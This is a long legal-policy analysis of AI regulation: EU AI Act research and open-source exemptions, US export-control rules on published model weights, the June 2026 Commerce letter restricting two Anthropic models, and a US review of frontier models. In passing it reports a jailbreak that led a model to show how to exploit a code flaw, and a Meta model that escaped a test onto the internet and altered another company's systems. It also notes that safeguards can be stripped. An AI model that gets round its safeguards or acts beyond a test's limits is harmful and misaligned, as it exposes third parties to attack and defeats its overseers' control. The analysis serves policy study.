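Companies gain little by calling their work "research" when a law applies based on scale. The European exemptions give them more reason to do so. In 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued that its research exemption allowed regulatory arbitrage, or arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarizes her argument.

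Colonna starts from the reasonable premise that modern research crosses disciplines and involves many public and private organizations. Meszaros and colleagues add that some public funders support only projects that have a company as a partner, even when the results have no known practical use yet.

She then argues that the proposed Act failed to acknowledge this complexity. The adopted Article 2(6) partly addresses it with the words "specifically" and "sole," which exclude from the exemption a project that openly serves both science and a product. But these words do little to stop a company that conceals its commercial aim, and they cause trouble for honest partnerships, whose members may not know in advance whether their work will lead to a product.

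Colonna then looks for gaps, ambiguities and contradictions that someone could use "as a shield" against the Act's duties. Meszaros and colleagues describe several hypothetical schemes. In one, a Belgian company trains a model on data from Europe and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. In another, a developer splits a diagnostic platform into three systems, gets approval to test one in a hospital and lets the other two, supposedly still in the laboratory, benefit from the live data. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it, and lists disputes over the AI Act's scope as the first tier of such conduct.

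Meszaros and colleagues expect most of their schemes to fail, because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU wherever the developer is. This argument works well against the split platform but less well against the Indian trial, whose patients are all outside the EU. More generally, both exemptions end before ordinary commercial sale, so a company that needs customers can use them to delay compliance but not to avoid it. The research label is therefore most useful to a company that can profit from a model without supplying it to anyone.

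Other critics worry that vague exemptions will deter real research. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, compare these exemptions to the research provisions of the EU's data protection law, which lawmakers meant to be flexible but which often burdened small institutions with paperwork. They fear that researchers will choose projects because they are legally safe. This is compatible with Colonna's conclusion, since a large company can pay lawyers to defend a doubtful reading of "scientific research," while a small laboratory facing the same doubt may drop the project.

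The evidence for arbitrage is still mostly hypothetical. No court or regulator appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a company's claim to either exemption. The nearest comparison is in copyright law, where a Hamburg court accepted a defendant as a research organization that could use an EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training* criticizes the court for equating text and data mining with AI training, and warns that commercial developers may test how far they can work with research organizations to benefit from the exception. That would be close to what Colonna predicted, though under a different law.

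There is also little official guidance. In late 2025 the Commission announced several sets of AI Act guidelines for 2026. Its plan, reposted by the European Office of Cyprus as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, noted requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), particularly for pre-clinical research and product development. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published final guidelines on either article.

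### A secret research model under each rule

Suppose a company has offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris and earns more than $500 million a year. In early 2027 it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations and calls the project research. Its engineers use the model for a year to write code and design the company's next products. The company publishes nothing, and in 2028 it begins selling access to the model.

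In Europe, the development-phase exemption applies to a company during training, even if it already plans to sell the model. The same company has no exemption in the United States, because SB 53 covers it from the start of training and New York exempts only academic institutions and Empire AI.

How the law treats the year of internal use is disputed. Pistillo reads the development-phase exemption as ending when the Paris engineers start using the model for everyday work. To use it, they need an interface and other software, which turn the model into an AI system that the company has put into service for its own use. Recital 97 treats a model built into its developer's own system as placed on the market once that system goes into service, so the duties for general-purpose models would begin too.

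The company could reply that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when they reach the market, and that Recital 97 also lifts the model duties for work that is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that designs the company's next products may well fail that test. Commission guidelines from 2025 also list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo still calls the application of the Act to internal use an open question. His argument is stronger for the system than for the model, because the Act's definition of putting into service expressly includes a developer's own use of a system. For the model, his argument depends on a recital. Excluding the Paris office from the project might not avoid the Act, which can also apply to a foreign system if people use its output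 in the EU.

The scientific-use exemption probably never applied, because the company did not build its general-purpose model specifically for science and certainly did not use it solely for science. The exemption might have covered the whole year if the engineers had built the model only to study how such models work and had kept it out of products. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether such a model would retroactively lose its research status once the company saw commercial value in it, a question the Act does not settle.

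California's law is much clearer about that year. Even if the company calls the work research, it must manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

Once the company sells access in Europe, both EU exemptions have ended, however they are read. Some duties apply even before the sale. Pistillo notes that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. In California, the company must publish its report on the model by the time customers get access.

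Section 734.8 of the EAR would not have excluded the company's technology as research, even during training, because the company never intended to publish it. If the EU had the same condition, the company could not have claimed the research exemption for its secret model, but a university team that released its model with a paper would have kept its exemption. However, the company could have claimed that it meant to publish later, which is hard to disprove while a project is running. And if it had then posted the weights, anyone could have downloaded a powerful model that the Act had never required anyone to assess.

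## When information counts as published in export law

Posting model weights may end a developer's exemption under the EU AI Act, but it can qualify the weights for an exclusion under US export law. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes "published" unclassified technology and software, regardless of who produced them or why. A company whose work could never count as fundamental research can still use this exclusion by making the results public.

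### What "published" means in the EAR

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats information as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Members of the public must be able to get it, and those who get it must be free to pass it on. The rule lists five ways to do this:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information
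- libraries and other collections open to the public
- conferences, trade shows and similar events that the interested public can generally attend
- unlimited distribution in any form, including on public websites
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public if they accept it

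These are only examples, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it proposed the wording in 2015, so a new way of making a file available to everyone can also qualify. Offering subscriptions to a hosted AI model does not publish the model, because subscribers receive its answers but not its weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security considers a conference open even if it invites only leading researchers, provided that all technically qualified people may apply, the fee roughly matches the costs, and attendees can take notes. The organizers may forbid recordings, but if they forbid notes, the conference is no longer open and a speaker who presents controlled technology may need a license.

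The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to consider price when deciding whether information counted as published. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), a set of official questions and answers, describes a consulting firm that prints manuals on building chip factories for about $500 each and sells them for $15,000. BIS answered that the manuals were subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the price was above the cost of reproduction and distribution. The same information in a public library would not have been subject to the EAR. The current rules have no price limit for publications, so an expensive manual that anyone can buy and pass on appears to count as published.

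Section 734.7 does not require that the information be harmless or that an official approve its release. This worried some commenters on the 2015 proposal. One observed that, under this wording, publishing controlled technology would free it from control. Another called internet posting a "loophole," because the website might be obscure and the file might stay up only briefly. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless confirmed in 2016 that published technology is not subject to the EAR. Under its guidance, the EAR also do not cover technology that "is made public by the transaction in question." Publishing therefore needs no license, even if emailing the same file to one foreign customer the day before would have needed one.

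A commenter also pointed out that the definition does not deal with information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws. On that reading, a company's secret weights might still count as published if a thief posted them, even though the thief could go to prison.

In an older answer about patents, BIS said it excludes public information because anyone can take the technology from the public record and pass it on, which makes export controls that deny access to it "impossible." This reasoning is convincing for a file that is already public, but much less so for one that is still secret, because a license requirement could keep it secret. It also doesn't explain why BIS excludes the act of publication.

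Most open-weight models meet the definition because anyone can download them from a public site. The difficult cases involve license terms. BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination, and a limit on use, such as a ban on surveillance, does not stop anyone from passing the model on. But some terms forbid recipients to share copies, and some developers approve applicants one at a time. Those conditions are hard to reconcile with the definition, so a model commonly called open may not be "published" under the EAR.

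### The ITAR's public domain

The ITAR have a similar exclusion under a different name. Information in the "public domain" is not subject to their controls, according to the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. This includes information available through bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries and patents, in the definition that CustomsMobile, a trade regulation website, reproduced in February 2026.

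The ITAR definition is narrower than the EAR definition in two ways. Under ITAR, a conference counts only if it takes place in the United States, whereas BIS says the country makes no difference under the EAR. ITAR's general route, public release in any form, applies only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency." The ITAR list does not mention websites, so an engineer who posts controlled missile data online without approval cannot rely on the general route, even though posting EAR-controlled machine-tool data would publish it immediately.

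The entries for bookstores and libraries do not mention approval. Read literally, they would let an author put technical data into the public domain by getting a manual onto a library shelf. In June 2015 the State Department proposed to close this gap by stating that technical data released without government authorization would not be in the public domain.

Thirty commenters wrote to BIS to object to a provision in State's proposed definition that had no counterpart in the EAR, although BIS had no power to change it. State then left "public domain" out of the definitions it completed in June 2016. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS and DDTC Finalize Export Control Definitions* lists a new definition of "published" only for Commerce. State planned to return to the subject in a separate proposal, but the 2026 text still has the same routes into the public domain as the Code of Federal Regulations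 (2014).

The State Department's approach lets officials act while the information is still secret. But it also makes people ask the government for permission before they speak, which became an issue in lawsuits over computer files for making guns. The rule would apply to an AI developer only if its model's weights counted as technical data for a defense article, which is possible for a model built for a weapon but unlikely for a general chatbot.

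### Files that are ready to make a gun

In January 2020 BIS added a carve-back to section 734.7, a clause that returns to control some items that the general exclusion would otherwise cover. Under paragraph (c), software or technology for producing a firearm, or the frame or receiver that forms its core, remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it on the internet in an electronic format and it is "ready for insertion" into equipment that can use it to make the part or the whole gun.

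The two formats the regulation names are AMF, which describes an object's shape for a 3D printer, and G-code, which directs the movements of a computer-controlled machine tool. Other information about making guns, such as a gunsmithing manual or a drawing that a machinist would have to interpret, stays outside the EAR once it is public. Even a printed book of G-code appears to fall outside paragraph (c), which covers only internet posting.

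The paragraph covers files based on what they can do because a machine-ready file replaces most of the skill usually needed to turn information into a weapon. The owner of a suitable machine can load the file and let the machine do much of the work, without having to learn machining as the reader of a manual would. The format requirement also means that libraries and journals do not have to judge whether a text about guns is dangerous. However, people can dispute whether it covers files that need one more conversion before a machine can read them.

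BIS could write a similar clause for model weights, which are also close to ready for use: a person who downloads them needs a suitable computer and some freely available software. But an official can work out from a gun file what it makes. A weights file is a long list of numbers, whether the model writes poems or malware, and nobody can tell which without running it. A carve-back for weights would need a substitute for inspection, such as the amount of computing used in training or the results of capability tests. (Section 734.7 has one other carve-back, for certain published encryption software.)

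### Model weights on the control list

BIS first put model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, using training compute as the threshold. Entry 4E091, created by the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the control as a worldwide license requirement.

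According to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), the control also covered certain weights that foreign developers produced abroad with advanced chips made using US technology or equipment. But a new license exception called AIA let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export their closed weights without applying for a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. An American company could have sent its weights to a data center in Canada, for example.

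Entry 4E091 left out weights that were "published" under section 734.7(a). In the preamble to the rule, BIS judged that for the time being the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks, and noted that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. That judgment concerned the models of early 2025, and BIS could have revisited it. But published technology is outside the EAR, so to control published weights BIS would have needed a carve-back like the one for gun files as well as a change to the list.

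*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exclusion left most open-source AI development outside a system meant to slow China's progress. This describes the rule correctly, but the largest open models released by then had used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a control at the same threshold would have covered few or none of them. The objection would have become more serious as open models grew.

The rule never included that test. The government announced the withdrawal of 4E091 in May 2025 but did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026. During those 18 months, the control still existed, but the government had promised not to use it. The Commerce Department did not cite 4E091 when it decided to restrict two closed models in June 2026.

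### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce covering its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Such a letter immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without the months of notice and public comment that rulemaking normally takes. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

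The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

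The letter required a license for far more people than these services employ, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent." Anthropic shut down both models within hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Rozenshtein reports that, according to former White House AI czar David Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and make a working cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Steptoe's *The Weekly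 Inference* newsletter describes a jailbreak that led the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. That sounds closer to Anthropic's version, although even one working method of attack can matter.

On June 26 a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but it did not ease the controls on Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that Commerce's AI laboratory had tested. The government thus used an export license requirement to obtain a product change, although no published standard specified what the filter had to achieve.

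### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted a court to undo. The legal question is still open, so it would come up again with any future letter about a hosted model.

The case against the government begins with the definition of a deemed export, which requires a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, a release happens when a foreigner inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns it in an exchange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user does neither. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also said that potential access to technology is not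 enough to count as a release.

The government's past conduct supports this argument. Mayer Brown traces BIS's older position on cloud software to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

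Harvard Law Review also compares a model's answers to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of learning from a model's answers should not make them one either. The comparison works only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. Anthropic's better argument about users in other countries is that the weights never leave its servers.

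Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the broadest of several arguments for the government: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good reason for Congress to want a control, but a court would still have to find that an export had occurred.

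Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to cite the risk of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability without copying its weights. But because it takes so many queries, the concern supports limits on bulk use better than a ban that would also stop a Canadian lawyer from getting help with a contract.

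The government has a better argument about outputs. The EAR define technology as information needed for the "development," "production" or "use" of certain items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack. An article in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, makes a similar case for weapons. Plans for a missile guidance system are as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. On this view, a model that gives a foreign user such plans has released controlled technology, wherever its weights are located.

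BIS's guidance lends this view some support. If a British employee remotely opens controlled technology stored on an American server, the company needs the same authorization as for an export to Britain. Remote access can therefore be an export when the person sees the technology itself. A hosted model is different because most of its answers contain nothing controlled.

The outputs argument justifies a control on particular answers much more easily than the control Commerce imposed. The letter required a license for the two models themselves and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone develop. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign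 military intelligence. But that concern explains a ban on users in Beijing better than one that also covers users in Toronto.

### The incentive to publish

Commerce required a license before a foreigner could ask Fable 5 a question. If Anthropic had already published the weights, that foreigner could have downloaded and run the model without a license. Harvard Law Review calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for the company.

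The exclusion may even have been available after the letter arrived. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and BIS's guidance is that these do not include technology made public by a transaction. Together, the rule and the guidance suggest that a company barred from answering a single Canadian's prompt could still have published the model's weights worldwide. The text gives a company some basis for trying this, but Commerce would surely have contested the reading. It could have argued that the interim controls authorized by the statute do not depend on the EAR's definition of "published," or quickly amended section 734.7.

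The government's review process, which is separate from export law, also favors open release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the Trump administration's guidelines for reviewing the safety of new frontier models. Government involvement has already constrained developers of hosted models. Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organizations approved by the White House. Because the review is voluntary, the exemption mainly spares open developers delay and informal pressure.

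Seen purely as risk control, this arrangement is backwards, because the government restricted the kind of model that a developer can most easily fix.

It is less clear how many companies would publish a model for this reason. Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models, and publishing the weights of its newest one would have let competitors sell access to it too. That would have been a much larger loss than the one from the order, which lasted 18 days. The incentive is stronger for a company that earns little from access or has not yet decided how to release its next model.

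Standing controls on closed weights are also light currently. With 4E091 gone, no entry on the control list covers model weights as such, so unpublished weights would usually be EAR99, the category for unlisted items. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a license. Developers of closed models have more reason to fear another letter like the one of June 12, because such a letter can arrive without warning and cover every foreign user. Companies cannot plan for that, so the risk can give them a stronger reason to publish than a predictable license requirement would.

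### What controls can reach after publication

In a September 2026 piece, Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at "the right chokepoints." A chokepoint here is something users of a published model still need and a government can still withhold. BIS's rules contain a few possible examples.

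Computing power matters most. Anyone can copy a published model, but a company needs many advanced chips to train a large successor or serve millions of users. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The rule applies worldwide, including to data centers that already have their chips. Operators need a license to begin supplying such companies, and those already supplying them when the rule appeared must obtain one within 90 days or face export restrictions. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores, because it does not consider them a comparable threat.

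BIS wants to limit computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them, so the rule can indirectly affect what a Chinese company does with weights it downloaded legally. The company keeps the weights, but the license requirement applies to chips and data centers regardless of how the company obtained its model.

Export controls could also reach private improvements to a published model. Suppose an American company downloads open weights, fine-tunes them on confidential data about chip design and keeps the result secret. BIS holds that modifying an existing design creates a new item, with its own technology. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuned weights would be subject to the EAR even though the published originals are not. Whether they needed a license would depend on what they contained, where they were going and who would use them.

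Export law can also control the help people give others in using a published model. An expert who advises a foreign laboratory on using an open model may reveal unpublished technology, and that disclosure can require a license. BIS generally does not control services themselves, but it does control help that contributes to weapons proliferation and dealings with people it has barred from receiving exports. Publishing a model therefore does not make it lawful for an American to help a foreign weapons program use it.

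These controls work best against large organizations, which buy chips in bulk, hire experts and leave records. They do little against a small group that wants a model for one harmful purpose, because the group may be able to fine-tune and run a small model on a computer it already owns.

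## Exemptions for open-source and open-weight models in AI laws

Export controls can restrict the chips that people need to run a published model at scale. AI laws can apply earlier, by imposing duties on the developer before anyone downloads the weights. Several governments make allowances for open models, but their scope varies widely. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork. The US government's voluntary review of powerful new models excludes open models entirely, and China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public.

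### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate exemptions for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or spam filters, and for the general-purpose models that developers build into them.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licenses, except for high-risk systems, systems that Article 5 bans, and systems under Article 50, which requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark AI-generated content. These exceptions include most of what the Act regulates. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but it would have almost no duties even without the exemption. An open-source tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so the Act applies to it as it would to a commercial tool.

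For general-purpose models, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) reduce the provider's duties but keep the model under the Act. (The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name.) The EU's executive body, which alone enforces these duties, explained them in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that qualifies for the exemption does not have to:

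- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation for the authorities to request
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners' decisions to reserve their works from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

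The Commission justifies this division on the grounds that anyone can examine open weights, but the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. This is a good reason to exempt developers from providing the documentation that other companies need, since those companies can download the model and try it. It is a weaker reason to exempt them from keeping the file that authorities can request, because nobody can learn from the weights how the developer tested the model before release.

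### The threshold for systemic risk

An open model loses the exemption if it has "systemic risk," the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The provider must then produce all the documentation, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

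Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, but the developer of an open-weight model has already made them public. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but the provider of an open model cannot really do this. The most important duties for an open model are therefore those the provider performs before release.

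A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve, so the provider of an open model somewhat above 10^25 operations may have a good case once newer models surpass it. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. Safeguards don't count towards a rebuttal, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has systemic risk that someone must keep managing. That reasoning fits open-weight models well, since users can remove their safeguards.

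The way the Commission counts operations may also help some open developers. If they train a model on private data generated by a larger model, they must count the computing used to generate the data but not the computing used to train the larger model, so a fairly capable open model could stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

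People who fine-tune an open model usually take on none of the provider's duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. Few modifications come close to this. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, though it can greatly increase the danger. A person who did this might count as a provider under the general standard, even though they would fall well below the compute threshold.

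### What makes a license free and open-source

The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A license that withholds any one of these rights does not qualify. According to the Commission, developers may not:

- limit the model to research or noncommercial use
- forbid people to redistribute it
- restrict its use once a company's user numbers exceed a threshold
- require separate commercial licenses for particular uses

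For security reasons, developers may verify who downloads a model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. They may also require credit, and may require people who distribute modified versions to use the same license terms.

The guidelines are less consistent about safety. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond requiring credit and matching license terms, but a later one permits proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Under the later paragraph, a developer could probably forbid the use of its model for weapons development, but a ban on building competing products would be much harder to defend as a safety measure.

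The model must also be free of charge, and the Commission defines payment broadly. A developer loses the exemption if it lets academics use a model for free but charges companies, or if users have to buy support to get access. The same applies if the model is available only on the developer's own website and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer does so strictly for the model's security. A developer can still sell optional services alongside a free model, such as a premium version with extra features.

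Finally, the developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training data.

The provider decides for itself whether it meets these conditions and needs no approval before release. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

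### Three licenses under the guidelines

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has the MIT license. This short, standard license lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice, so it easily meets the Commission's conditions. The model's size is no obstacle either. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of training tokens. The model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

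6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the threshold for systemic risk. R1 probably qualifies for the exemption, provided that DeepSeek has published enough information on how to use it.

Under Meta's July 2024 license for Llama 3.1, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse. The Commission gives almost exactly this user threshold as an example of a disqualifying term, so Meta loses the exemption even though very few companies have that many users. The largest version of the model, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, also exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. The smallest took fewer than 10^24, so only the license disqualifies it.

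Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT license that is harder to classify. A commercial product must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The Commission allows developers to require credit but not to restrict use based on the number of users, and Moonshot's term requires credit based partly on the number of users. The term is probably acceptable, because a large company can use the model without permission as long as it gives credit, but a strict reading of the guidelines could rule it out.

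None of the three models is likely to be a test case soon. Their developers released them before August 2, 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer describes a model as open but keeps important parts of it closed. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access. It found that many of the systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and that many developers withheld information about their training data.

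Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that a law relying on a single feature, such as the license, would invite this. The AI Act's exemption requires more than a license, but it does not require developers to release their training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model could fail to meet that definition and still qualify for the exemption. The summary of training content that every provider must publish partly makes up for the difference.

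The survey shows that developers exaggerate their openness, but not that they do so to escape the AI Act. Calling a model "open" also attracts programmers and good publicity. A false claim would spare a developer little work under the Act, because the exemption mostly waives documents that a careful developer would write anyway, and it waives nothing for models with systemic risk. Developers have more reason to make false claims under a rule that exempts open models completely.

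The Commission gained the power to punish false claims on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate the model and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office. They are well placed to notice a false claim because they don't receive the documentation.

### The American review of frontier models

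In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review of the most powerful new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing under this program but does not exempt open-weight models.

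The exemption appeared in August, in a more detailed framework that the White House showed to selected companies but did not publish. People at the briefings told reporters about it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the terms. The framework limits the review to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either criterion. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption.

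Hess says the exemption covers only models made by American companies, a limit that Axios does not mention. The difference matters little in practice while the program is voluntary, because Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to American intelligence agencies. It would matter a great deal if Congress made the review compulsory.

The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Few open developers could check this, because the White House had excluded most of them from the briefings. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions*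 (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders could not establish which models it covers. BIS, by contrast, has made public its rule on published information, along with years of worked examples.

### Why the review leaves out open models

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. Users can strip the safeguards from open weights, which would make a safety review fairly pointless, and the administration wants American companies to release more open models to compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open source. Lobbying may also have played a part. Mitchell reports that Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, a chip company that also develops open models, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the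 week before the briefing.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, gives the fullest defense of the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed model is fixed and the government can test it before release, while an open model soon turns into thousands of variants as people fine-tune it and connect it to other tools. A test of the original could therefore be out of date within days and would give users false confidence. He wants developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, and the government to test the systems people actually run, including their tools and network access.

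In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against exempting open-weight models and gives an example from Meta. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from the review just because its weights would be released.

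MacCarthy also answers the objection that users can strip the safeguards. He points out that people can remove them from closed models too, by fine-tuning the models or training a copy on their answers. This reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account. The better reply is that the government's test measures what a model can do, and a model keeps that ability without its safeguards. Because users may remove the safeguards, reviewers have more reason to learn before release how dangerous the model would be without them.

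Oktenli's point about variants is stronger, since fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable than it was when the government tested it. But a test would still show what the model can do at a minimum. If the original can already break into a well-defended network, the government does not need to test every variant to know there is a problem.

How the government should respond to a bad result is a harder question. MacCarthy wants to ban dangerous open models that fail their assessments. Critics of such bans reply that weights spread around the world within minutes of release, so only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy counters that most people get weights from a few large websites and run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. Enforcing a ban against them would make the model less convenient for ordinary companies to use, but would do less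 to stop a foreign intelligence service. MacCarthy concedes that developers and users abroad are the real difficulty, and he hopes for an agreement with China.

The exemption also gives the government less time than it may seem to. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in July 2026, the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds and the government reviews a closed model in January, an open model with similar abilities could be available by the summer without any review. Reviewing the closed model still gives useful early warning, because banks and hospitals can fix their software in the meantime.

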